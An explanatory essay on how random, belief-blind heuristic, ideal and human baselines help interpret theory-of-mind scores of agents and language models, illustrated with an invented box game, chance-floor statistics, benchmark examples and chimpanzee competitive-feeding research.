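# Random, heuristic, ideal and human baselines for judging how an agent reasons

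## What the baselines are for, and which rival explanations they must cover

A baseline is the score that a well-understood procedure gets on a task. Evaluators use it to interpret the score of an agent whose workings they understand less well. Psychologists who test children or chimpanzees need baselines, and so do researchers who test artificial agents, including large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). They need them because they can see an agent's answers but usually not how it reached them. An agent that gets 80 out of 100 items right may have reasoned as the test's designers intended, or it may have followed a simpler procedure that happens to give the right answer 80 times.

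The problem is acute in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to others and use these to predict or act. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a word game that makes the problem easy to see. Two language models, each given a profession to play, receive the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word related to neither. When each player knows the other's profession, the word related to both is the sensible choice. A player can find it by working out what the partner knows and will expect, or by looking for the word closest in meaning to both professions, without considering the partner's mind at all.

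Rocca and colleagues had a language model sort the players' written reasoning into four levels: shallow (word meanings or luck), behavioural (what the partner will do), other-directed (what the partner knows) and recursive (what the partner thinks the player knows). In this version of the game, some successes came from shallow or behavioural reasoning, more often among models that did poorly across the game as a whole. The sorting may be unreliable, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the model that did the sorting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the fourteen tested. But the score would be ambiguous even without the sorting, since players can win by matching word meanings alone.

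### Four reference points

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) introduce their comparisons in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* by saying that "performance is difficult to interpret without simpler baselines". Evaluators compare agents against higher standards as well as lower ones, and can choose from random, heuristic, ideal and human baselines.

A *policy* is the rule, learned or written by hand, by which an agent picks its action from what it has observed. A random policy ignores the observation and picks among the options at random. Its expected score on a given set of options is the *chance floor*. An agent that scores no higher than this gives no sign of using any information. A higher score means the agent is using some information, but comparing it with the floor doesn't show which information.

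A *belief-blind rule* is a hand-written policy that uses visible cues but doesn't track what the other agent knows or believes, such as going to the nearest reward or copying the partner's last move. It is used to measure how much of a test can be solved through *shortcuts*, which are regularities that lead to right answers without the *intended reasoning* (the reasoning the designers want to detect). If a two-line rule scores 80, an agent's score of 80 is weak evidence that it is doing anything more sophisticated than the rule.

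The upper baseline is an ideal reference, which can be either an *informed oracle* or an *ideal observer*. The oracle is given hidden facts that the tested agent has to infer, such as the other agent's true beliefs. The ideal observer draws the best possible inference from exactly the evidence the tested agent has. An agent may fall short of the oracle merely because nobody in its position could have known what the oracle knew.

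The *human reference* is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same task under stated conditions. People forget things and misread instructions, so their score is not a ceiling. It indicates how minds score on the task when almost everyone agrees they have the ability in question.

### Orders of belief

The standard example of a theory-of-mind test is the Sally–Anne test, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave to 61 children in a 1985 study. A doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is no longer there. Of the 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 answered correctly, compared with four of the 20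 autistic children. Children who fail typically name the box, where they know the marble is.

The child has to keep track of Sally's *epistemic state*, meaning what she knows, does not know, or wrongly believes at a given moment. Epistemic states can be about other epistemic states, and researchers count these layers in *orders*. What I know is order zero (the marble is in the box), what you know is first order (Sally thinks it is in the basket), and what you think I know is second order (what Anne thinks Sally believes).

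Researchers do not all define level zero of theory of mind in the same way. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) assigns the observer of the Sally–Anne scene a depth of mentalising of zero. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reserves zero for an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment.

| What the agent models | Sclar and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues | *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* |
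|---|---|---|---|
| No other mind | none, or zeroth order if it tracks its own knowledge | depth −1 | ToM-0 |
| The other agent | first order | depth 0 | ToM-1 |
| The other agent's model of it | second order | depth 1 | ToM-2 |

So whether a "zeroth-order" agent models anybody depends on the paper. The numbers below follow Sclar and colleagues.

### A ladder of policies

Sclar and colleagues give the orders a formal shape, as policies with more and more to go on. Let $s_t$ be the state of the whole world at time $t$, and $\omega_i(s_t)$ the part of it that agent $i$ can observe. An agent with no theory of mind acts on its current observation and nothing else:

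$$\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid \omega_i(s_t))$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action of agent $i$ at time $t$. A zeroth-order agent also has a memory, written $h_t^{(i)}$, and can reason over its own knowledge:

$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid \omega_i(s_t),\, h_t^{(i)})$$

An agent that reasons about other minds adds an estimate of the mental state of every other agent. With $\hat h_t^{(i,j)}$ for agent $i$'s estimate of agent $j$'s state, and $n$ agents in all, its policy is

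$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid \omega_i(s_t),\, h_t^{(i)},\, \hat h_t^{(i,1)}, \ldots, \hat h_t^{(i,i-1)},\, \hat h_t^{(i,i+1)}, \ldots, \hat h_t^{(i,n)})$$

The hat marks an estimate, since agent $i$ never sees $j$'s real state. At each step, $i$ updates this estimate from its previous memory, its previous observation and its previous estimates of everyone.

SymmToM, an environment that Sclar and colleagues built, shows how memory and an estimate of what others know each help an agent. Agents walk about a grid and earn rewards by hearing new pieces of information and passing them on. They can see the whole grid but hear only their neighbours. An agent that has collected every piece can go to a special cell for a large reward, but it then forgets what it has learned from others. An agent needs memory to tell when its collection is complete. It also needs an estimate of what the others know to judge who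 holds a piece it lacks and which of its own pieces would be new to a neighbour. Learning agents that kept such an estimate earned more than agents without one.

From the ladder comes a condition on tasks. A task tests theory of mind, on this view, only if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ differs from every zeroth-order policy:

$$\pi^* \neq \pi_i(\cdot \mid \omega_i(s_t),\, h_t^{(i)}) \quad \text{for every zeroth-order } \pi_i$$

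In other words, no agent that lacks an estimate of other minds can play the task perfectly. Wagner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering errors. They split a theory-of-mind task into deciding whether and how deeply to model other minds, and then reasoning correctly at that depth. A correct answer supports the conclusion that the agent modelled other minds only if the task requires such modelling, and even then they add a caveat about spurious correlations.

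When both players in the word game know both professions, they can succeed by associating words, so that version fails the condition. In another version, only one player knows the other's profession. That player must choose the word that suits its partner, rather than its own word or the shared one, because the partner has no grounds for choosing anything else. In this version, most of the models settled on the expected word in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games.

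However, the condition concerns only perfect play. A task can satisfy it and still let a zeroth-order policy earn 95 per cent of the best possible score, in which case an agent that scores 95 per cent has shown very little. Evaluators need to know what the best simple policy scores, and an inequality between policies does not provide that figure.

It also depends heavily on what counts as an agent's own memory. Agent $i$ computes its estimate of $j$ from its own past. If its memory holds the complete history, including who was looking where and when, then a zeroth-order policy has the same information and could in principle choose the same action in every situation without forming anything we would call a belief about $j$. The inequality is meaningful only if $h_t^{(i)}$ covers something narrower, such as what $i$ knows about the world. Whether an agent with a complete record and the right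 actions has theory of mind depends on whether the term describes what an agent does or how it does it, and researchers have not agreed on that.

### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether LLMs have theory of mind to this ambiguity. People see an action $A$ and infer the mental state $M$ behind it by some mental procedure $f$. A model given the same $A$ returns some $M'$ by a procedure $f'$. The weakest claim is that $M = M'$, meaning that the model gives the answers people give. A stronger claim is that $f = f'$, meaning that it also reaches them the same way. The strongest is that this shared procedure is theory-like, meaning that the observer has an inner model of how minds produce actions and runs it backwards to infer $M$ from $A$. Each claim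 includes the one before it, and evidence for the weakest is not evidence for the others.

A program that only looks up products in a table, and adds the correct entry each time it misses one, will answer more and more questions without ever learning to multiply. A robot could pass the mirror test in a similarly limited way. In that test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognising itself if it reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection. An engineer could make a robot pass with a single instruction to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. Passing would not show that the robot recognises itself, but it would be hasty to conclude that the test is useless for children, who presumably do not run that instruction.

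Researchers who credit LLMs with theory of mind, Hu and colleagues observe, mostly rely on matching answers. Those who deny it mostly rely on altered stories that break the match, and so on signs of a different procedure. Both can be right. Hu and colleagues themselves side with computation, though they admit in a footnote that it is unclear what "the same" would mean when one side is a pattern of activity in a network and the other may be a psychologist's symbolic description. (People are not pure cases either. Plenty of them get seven times eight from a memorised table.)

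Two procedures that agree on every item in a test may disagree on a new one. Evaluators who have only scores can therefore add *diagnostic trials*, which are items on which the intended reasoning and a rival rule give different answers. Hu and colleagues describe a story that is not diagnostic: Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model that predicts Anne will look in the kitchen may have followed Anne's belief, or it may have learned from its training text that forks are found in kitchens. If Anne instead leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, following Anne's belief gives "bedroom" and the learned association gives "kitchen".

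Low scores on altered items also have rival explanations, because an agent can fail these items for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Several LLMs correctly predict that a woman who reads "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn will expect chocolate, but they still predict this when the story makes the bag transparent. A model could make this mistake because it does not connect transparent plastic with being able to see inside. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which people also did worse on stories of this kind.

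The same division exists in research on human mind-reading, where the debate is about how theory of mind works, not whether people have it. On a *model-based* account, people have an intuitive theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they invert it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. On a *cue-based* account, they judge directly from visible features, for example that someone wants an object because she reached for it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the two accounts against each other in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Their participants watched animations of a hungry student choosing among food trucks. In one, he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. People judge that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected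 to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears in the scene.

Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements in 73 such scenarios with the predictions of a full model of a rational agent and of a motion heuristic, which weighs movement towards one truck or another and represents no mental states. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of what the student desired, and the heuristic's at 0.62. For judgements of what he believed, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.77. Had the experimenters asked only about beliefs, which one might expect to be harder to infer from movement, the heuristic would have looked as good an explanation of human mind-reading as the full model. Its correlation for beliefs somewhat overstated the heuristic's fit, because its predictions fell mostly into two clusters with little variation inside them, but the correlation alone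 doesn't show this.

"Success" in behaviour can also mean different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates predicting what another agent thinks or does from adapting one's own behaviour in response, which it calls functional theory of mind. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) give reason to doubt that an agent which adapts well must be predicting well. They had language models play fifty rounds of hide-and-seek, with two options in each round. The seeker gains a point when the players' choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents were programs with explicit beliefs, so the experimenters could check a model's reports against the truth.

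Training on recorded games raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as seeker against one of these opponents from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match. A second version that also learned to write out its strategy improved in both roles. But when Xie and colleagues asked this second version what its opponent believed, its reports were less accurate than a constant guess (an average squared error of 0.016, against 0.011 for the guess). That test covered only six short histories in a format unlike live play, so it is weak evidence of how well the model tracks beliefs in general. It does show that better play and poor belief reports can occur together. Xie and colleagues suggest that the likely rival explanations for good play are that the player exploits how often the opponent chooses each option, or regularities in the rewards.

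### The box game

The *box game*, an invented example based on competitive feeding experiments with chimpanzees, illustrates these comparisons. A large treat and a small treat are placed in two of five boxes. The agent sees where the treats go, whether anyone moves them, and what its opponent could and could not see. The opponent is stronger and moves first, going to where it believes the largest treat it knows about is. The agent must choose a box before the opponent moves, and it aims to get the best treat that the opponent will not take first. The game has 100 trials of five types.

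| Trial type | Trials | What the opponent missed | What the opponent takes | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 30 | nothing | the large treat | small |
| Large unseen | 20 | the placing of the large treat | the small treat | large |
| Swapped | 20 | a swap of the two treats, after it saw both placed | the small treat, expecting the large | large |
| Small unseen | 20 | the placing of the small treat | the large treat | small |
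| Swapped back | 10 | two swaps, the later one undoing the earlier | the large treat | small |

The small treat is right on 60 trials and the large one on 40.

In the "large unseen" trials, the opponent doesn't know where the large treat is, and in the "swapped" trials it is wrong about where the treat is, as Sally is about her marble. In the "small unseen" trials, the opponent doesn't know where the small treat is, but this makes no difference to where the opponent goes. In the "swapped back" trials, the opponent has missed two events, but its belief about the large treat is still true, so it ends up in the right place by luck. An agent that takes the large treat whenever it notices that the opponent missed something will go wrong on the "small unseen" and "swapped back" trials.

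The simplest agent acts only on what it sees at the moment of choice. On every trial it sees a large treat in one box and a small treat in another, so it can't tell the five types apart. The best it can do is take the small treat every time, which is right on 60 trials out of 100. To do better, it has to use earlier events, which it can do in several ways without considering the opponent's beliefs.

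### Listing the rivals

Before any agent plays, the evaluator therefore writes down the intended reasoning in steps that another person could check. In the box game, the agent is meant to note which placements and moves the opponent saw, infer from those where the opponent thinks each treat is, predict which box it will go to, and take the better treat that remains. The evaluator also lists every simpler way they can think of to produce the same answers. A list for the box game might begin like this.

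- The agent picks a box without regard to the treats or the opponent.
- It always leaves the large treat to the stronger animal and takes the small one.
- It keeps count of what the opponent took on earlier trials, finds that this was usually the large treat, and expects the same again.
- It takes the large treat whenever the opponent missed anything at all.
- It takes the large treat whenever it has seen exactly one swap. If swaps only ever happen behind the opponent's back, this works on every "swapped" trial, and the agent need not look at the opponent once.

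Listing the rival explanations is useful even before anyone computes a score. After enough trials, the agent that always defers and the agent that keeps count will make identical choices, so these 100 trials can't distinguish them. An evaluator who cares about the difference needs other trials, for instance with an opponent whose habits change. The list should also include explanations for failure. An agent might track the opponent's beliefs perfectly and still score badly because it has misunderstood who goes first. If people with the same instructions make the same mistake, the instructions are more likely to be at fault than the agent.

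Each rival explanation needs its own baseline. The first requires a random policy and the others require hand-written rules, while the failures require comparison with people and an ideal player. An evaluator can use an agent's score to rule out a rival explanation only if they know what score that explanation predicts on these trials.

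## Setting the chance floor with a random policy

The simplest rival explanation in the box game is random choice. The score it predicts is the chance floor, often just called "chance". A task can have more than one chance floor, because the score depends on which options the random policy chooses from and the probability it gives each one.

### Random choice among which options?

In the box game, an agent that picks uniformly among all five boxes is right on 20 per cent of trials, while one that picks uniformly between the two baited boxes is right on 50 per cent. Both are guessing, but the second already knows where the treats are and that they are worth having. Suppose an agent never goes to an empty box and is right on 10 of 20 trials. Its score is two and a half times what guessing among all five boxes would give, but no better than guessing between the baited ones. An evaluator testing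 whether an agent reasons about its opponent's beliefs should therefore use the 50 per cent floor, and can report separately how often the agent went to an empty box.

Chess researchers similarly restrict the random player to legal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes this as play with knowledge of the rules but no strategy or tactics. A player that tried to move between two randomly chosen squares would break the rules almost at once.

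Questions without listed options can also have a chance floor. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it from the range of values the right answers could take: 1 in 25 for counting the carbon atoms in a molecule, 1 in 6 for counting its rings, and zero for writing out its systematic name. In MindGames, a persuasion test, the floor is 7.5 per cent, set by a player that discloses facts at random.

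The right answers may also be unevenly spread over the options. A uniform guesser gains nothing from this. With $m$ options it is right $1/m$ of the time, whatever the spread, as Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove. A guesser that matches its choices to the answer frequencies does gain. If option $i$ is right on a share $q_i$ of the items and the guesser picks it with that same probability, its expected score is

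$$\sum_i q_i^2$$

The box game has a 60 to 40 split between the small treat and the large one, so this guesser scores 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 per cent. With a 90 to 10 split, it would score 82 per cent.

A player can do better still by always giving the most common answer, which scores 60 per cent in the box game. This policy isn't random, but it also ignores the individual trial. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports it alongside the uniform floor, because a model that beats only the uniform floor may have learned only which answer is most common.

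### Simulating the floor in long games

In a game with many moves, each random action changes what can happen next, so evaluators can seldom calculate the chance floor by hand. Instead, they have to run the random policy and record its score.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) uses a random policy to set the chance floor for eight video games from ProcGen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each game, tested them on new levels, and had a random policy play the same levels under the same scoring. In one game, heist, an agent earns ten points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise. The trained agents finished about 29 per cent of the new levels and random play finished about 32 per cent, so without the floor the agents' result could be mistaken for modest success. Agents from a longer training run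 scored 6.94 on the levels they had trained on, where random play scored 3.54, but they were still no better than random on new levels.

The chance floor also depends on which options the random policy chooses among. A ProcGen agent has 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 of them have different effects in any one game. A policy that chooses uniformly among all 15 therefore favors effects that several actions share.

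The floor also rises with the number of actions an agent may take, since more attempts give a random agent more chances to reach the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a set of turn-based puzzle games, accepts that random agents will occasionally finish the easy first level of a game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared methods on six of these games, with up to 4,000 actions in each. On the private games, a random agent solved six levels and an agent built on a language model solved five. The difference is too small to rank them, especially as the language model's figure comes from a single run. Without the random agent's result, though, a reader might have taken the five levels as evidence that the language model agent had some understanding of the games.

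### Testing a score against the floor

The floor is an average, and some random players will beat it by luck. If a random policy is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the probability that it gets at least $k$ right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The one-sided *p-value* of a score of $k$ is the share of random players that would do at least as well. It is not the probability that the agent was guessing. By convention, researchers call a score significantly above chance if its p-value is below 0.05.

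In 20 trials of the box game with a floor of 20 per cent, a guesser averages four right answers. It gets seven or more about 9 per cent of the time and eight or more about 3 per cent, so an agent needs eight to pass. With a floor of 50 per cent, a guesser gets 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time and 15 or more about 2 per cent, so an agent needs 15. These figures hold only if the trials are independent, which twenty rewordings of one story would not be.

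An agent that takes the large treat every time is right on 40 of the 100 trials in the box game. On 20 trials with the five types in the same proportions, it gets exactly eight right. That beats the 20 per cent chance floor at the 5 per cent significance level, even though the agent never considers the opponent. More trials make the problem worse, because over all 100 the p-value falls below 0.00001.

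Comparing scores with the 50 per cent floor identifies this agent, but not one that always takes the small treat. That agent scores 60 out of 100. An agent choosing at random would score at least that only about 3 per cent of the time, so the small-treat agent passes the test merely by telling the small treat from the large one.

For this reason, some evaluators add policies that need no more reasoning than random choice but act more consistently. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a set of Atari games for testing agents, used 37 simple baselines, including one policy for each action that only repeated that action. A stricter baseline is an agent trained without seeing the screen. In dodgeball, another ProcGen game, Keshari's agents were above the random floor in all six runs but scored −0.02 on a standard scale whose zero comes from such a blind agent.

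### Keeping the best of many tries

An LLM's score can change a great deal with the wording of its prompt or the worked examples in it, so researchers often try many prompts and report the best score. They may do the same with checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. But the best of ten scores is partly due to luck, so comparing it with the average score of one random guesser is unfair. Yauney and Mimno instead compare the best of $t$ attempts with the best of $t$ random guessers.

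Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ items right out of $n$. The probability that all $t$ guessers get at most $k$ right is $F(k)^t$, so the probability that the best of them gets exactly $k$ is $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$. The expected score of the best guesser is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\bigl[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\bigr]$$

On 50 items with two options each, a single random guesser scores 50 per cent on average, and the best of ten scores about 61 per cent. The p-value for a best score of $k$ from $t$ guessers is $1 - F(k-1)^t$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a single guesser's score. A score of 32 out of 50 has a p-value of about 0.03 if the researcher tried only one prompt. If it was the best of ten prompts, the p-value is about 0.28, and the researcher would need 35 right answers to claim a result above chance.

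Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, with up to 200 different sets of examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance floor in 255 of 288 comparisons. In 56 of those 255, or 22 per cent, it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. They had compressed the models to make the setting hard, so many scores were already close to chance. When they applied the correction to another team's published results, where each model had ten prompts, only 3 to 6 per cent of the results above the ordinary floor failed to beat the corrected one.

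Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many attempts there were. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of these stated how many times its researchers had used the test items.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but ten prompts for the same model are not. If their scores tend to rise and fall together, the best of them is less likely to score high by luck than the best of ten independent guessers, and the correction is too strict. With enough items, it is cleaner to choose the prompt on one set and test it once on another, where the ordinary floor applies. Yauney and Mimno also compared how well each floor, applied to the first set, predicts whether the chosen prompt will beat chance on the second. The ordinary floor was right slightly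 more often (82 per cent against 79), but largely because it predicted success almost every time and success was common. A prompt that cleared the corrected floor was more likely to beat chance on the second set than one that cleared the ordinary floor.

### Untrained networks and agents that do nothing

An untrained neural network is a different baseline from a random policy, although people may call both random agents. Its weights are random, but once they are set, it typically responds to the same observation in the same way each time. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, generated 10,000 small networks for each of several designs and tested them on simple control tasks without training them. In one task, CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Over 3 per cent of the simplest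 networks did this well enough to count as solving the task. Random pushes soon let the pole fall, but a network that happens to push towards the side where the pole is leaning can keep it up.

Each untrained network has a 3 per cent chance of solving CartPole, so someone who generates 100 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. An evaluator who uses untrained networks as a baseline therefore has to say whether the reported score is their average or their best. In the box game, an untrained network that responded only to the size of the treats might score 40 or 60, depending on which treat its weights favoured.

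A passive policy, which does nothing, can score above or below a random one. In the box game it scores zero, because it never chooses a box. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 per cent of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o, a capable language model of 2024, passed 35 per cent. Some customers ask for things the airline does not allow, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring program counts an empty response to them as a success. The problem is much smaller in the benchmark's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes 5 of 115.

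Doing nothing is a demanding baseline wherever things are already in good order. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish the value people get if nobody deploys an agent from the value they get if events unfold with no relation to what they want. They expect the second to be far lower in most cases, because people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves. Researchers who train agents to run power grids use a do-nothing agent as a standard baseline, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it scores zero on their usual scale. An agent with a negative score has therefore done worse than leaving the grid alone, which a comparison with random switching might not reveal.

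### Scores at chance and below it

An agent that scores at chance on one test may still have the ability being tested. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 language models each played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A second random player would score about 50 per cent, and only models trained to reason at length before answering did better. The other models lost 72 per cent of their games because they failed to supply a valid move in the required form, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. The random opponent checkmated them in only 3 per cent, so most of their losses were failures to follow instructions. They also played poorly, winning fewer than one game in a hundred and drawing nearly all the rest, but the score alone would not have distinguished the two problems.

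Too few trials can also hide an ability. Suppose an agent in the box game is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, against a floor of 50. In a test of 20 trials, it has only a 42 per cent chance of getting the 15 right answers it needs. Failing to find a difference from chance also doesn't show that there is none. To show that a score is equivalent to chance, an evaluator has to set in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Keshari tried this with the heist agents, but the data were too uncertain to support even that conclusion.

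A score well below chance is evidence of a systematic cause. In the box game, an agent that wrongly thinks it moves first will take the large treat every time and score 40, while a coin toss between the treats scores 50. The choice of test items can also push scores below chance. For the grammar part of *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the designers kept sentences that had misled at least two of a panel of language models. Other models that tended to make the same mistakes as the panel then scored well below chance.

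Another possible cause is how the evaluator runs the agent. A trained game-playing network usually gives a probability for each action, and the evaluator can either draw an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the ProcGen game miner, where random play scores 1.17, Keshari's networks scored 5.93 when drawing actions and 0.60 when always taking the most likely one. Keshari did not isolate the reason, but a plausible one is that an agent with a fixed response can repeat a failing route forever, while one that varies its actions eventually gets out.

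## Writing rules that ignore what the other agent knows

A random policy is a poor model of an agent that fails to track beliefs, because such an agent will usually still notice which treat is larger, whether a door was shut, and which box somebody touched last. A belief-blind rule uses cues like these, so its score estimates how well an agent can do with them alone. No other lower baseline is as informative. In the box game, one such rule is right on 90 of the 100 trials, and an evaluator who knew only that chance performance is 50 per cent would mistake a score of 90 for near mastery.

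A rule's score is a minimum estimate of how many trials can be solved from cues alone. If a rule scores 90, cues are enough for at least 90 trials, but someone may still find a rule that scores 95.

### Finding the strongest rule

Evaluators build this baseline in rounds. They list the cues the tested agent can see, write the strongest rule they can from those cues, and score it on the same trials as the agent. Then they look for trials on which the rule fails, called its diagnostic trials, and add more if there are only a few. In the next round, they try to write a new rule that handles the added trials.

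*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a honeybee experiment that was repeated to test a simpler explanation. In the 1980s the ecologist James Gould fed some foraging bees at a boat in the middle of a lake. They flew home and danced to indicate where it was, but no other bees set out for it. When he moved the boat close to the far shore, the dances did recruit others. Perhaps the recruits had found flowers in the middle of a lake hard to believe, or perhaps they simply avoided foragers that smelled of lake water. So the experimenters moved the whole hive to a field, with feeding stations in the same relative positions and no lake. The recruits still preferred the station that matched the shore. This rules out the smell rule, but a bee could still be following a rule of refusing to fly to any spot where it remembers water, without considering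 what the forager believes.

In the box game, the useful cues are the sizes of the treats, whether anything blocked the opponent's view, how many swaps there were, and whether the opponent saw the last event involving the large treat. The table shows how many choices a rule based on each cue gets right. For now, we assume that swaps happen only out of the opponent's sight.

| Rule | Informed (30) | Large unseen (20) | Swapped (20) | Small unseen (20) | Swapped back (10) | Score |
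|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Large if the opponent's view was ever blocked | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Large after exactly one swap | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Large if the last event involving the large treat was hidden from the opponent | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Belief tracking | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

"Always small" fails whenever the opponent doesn't know where the large treat is. The "ever blocked" rule fixes this but fails on the "small unseen" and "swapped back" trials. The 90-point rule doesn't account for what happened to the small treat, so it fails only on the "swapped back" trials.

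The swap-counting rule uses no information about the opponent, yet it scores higher than a rule that does. It succeeds because the design overlooks cases where the treats change places in full view of the opponent. If this happened on 15 of the 30 informed trials, the small treat would still be the right choice there, but the rule would choose the large one and its score would drop to 65. The other scores in the table would not change.

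Totals can hide how an agent does on the trials that matter. Let $a$ be the share of trials on which a rule is right, and let $S_{\text{same}}$ and $S_{\text{diag}}$ be the agent's scores on those trials and on the remaining, diagnostic ones. The agent's overall score is

$$S = a\,S_{\text{same}} + (1-a)\,S_{\text{diag}}$$

For the 90-point rule, $a$ is 0.9. An agent that scores 95 overall may have got anything from half to all of the "swapped back" trials right, and a coin toss between the treats would get half right. Ten of these trials are also too few. A coin toss gets eight or more of the ten right about 5.5 per cent of the time, so an agent would need nine to do significantly better. An evaluator who takes this rule seriously should run many more than ten and report them separately.

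How well a rule scores also depends on the size of the rewards. In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) describe a computer version of the chimpanzee experiments behind the box game. They make the large treat worth more than $n$ times as much as the small one, where $n$ is the number of boxes, because otherwise an agent that has lost track of the large treat would do better to take the small one than to guess. Suppose the large treat in the box game is worth six points and the small one is worth one. Belief tracking then scores 300 points and "always small" only 60, but "always large" scores 240 despite being right on just 40 trials, and the 90-point rule scores 290. The high reward therefore puts "always small" far behind belief tracking but brings the 90-point rule, which also ignores beliefs, close to it.

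### Competitive feeding

Research on chimpanzees made belief-blind rules a standard concern. In *competitive feeding*, two chimpanzees of unequal rank wait on opposite sides of a room while experimenters put food between them. The experimenters can close the dominant animal's door so that it does not see food being placed or moved, and then they release both animals. The subordinate will not fight for food that the dominant is heading for, so it has to judge where the dominant will go.

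Brian Hare and colleagues published the first such experiment in 2000. A dominant and a subordinate animal could both see one piece of food, but only the subordinate could see the other. Subordinates strongly preferred the piece that the dominant could not see. Other researchers disputed the result, but *Vicarious representation*, a paper on theories of social cognition, reports that a properly controlled replication found the same result.

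In 2001 Hare and colleagues followed up with three experiments, each on eight or nine chimpanzees, about what the dominant had seen earlier. One tested whether the subordinate could tell if a dominant had watched the food being hidden, another whether it could tell which of several dominants had watched, and the third whether it could tell which of several hidings a dominant had watched. According to the summary in *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), the chimpanzees distinguished informed, uninformed and misinformed opponents when one treat was at stake, but could not when there were two treats and the opponent knew about only one.

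With one treat, the rule "approach if something blocked the dominant's view" gives the same answers as tracking what the dominant knows. The rule and knowledge tracking give different answers when the dominant has missed one treat and seen another, as on the "small unseen" trials of the box game. The chimpanzees failed with two treats, so they may have followed the blocked-view rule all along, or they may have tracked knowledge about one treat but been unable to remember two.

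Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, two of Hare's co-authors, took the more generous view in 2008, concluding that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes the passage.

### The objection that a rule can mimic anything

Penn and Povinelli (2007) had already rejected this kind of conclusion in *On the lack of evidence*. They describe theory of mind as a function that infers another's mental state from what the subject can perceive. They argue that evidence for this function would be behaviour that the subject could not produce without it, and they give competitive feeding as an example of an experiment that cannot provide such evidence.

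The argument rests on a simple fact about functions. Let $c$ be everything the subject has observed. A mind-reader infers a mental state $m = f(c)$ and then picks an action $g(m)$. Now define

$$h(c) = g(f(c))$$

The rule $h$ maps observations directly to the action the mind-reader would take, so a subject that follows $h$ behaves just as the mind-reader does, in this experiment or any other. Western scrub-jays, for example, hide food and later move it if a competitor was watching. A jay could do this because it reasons that the competitor knows there is food here, or because it remembers only that the competitor's head was turned towards this spot.

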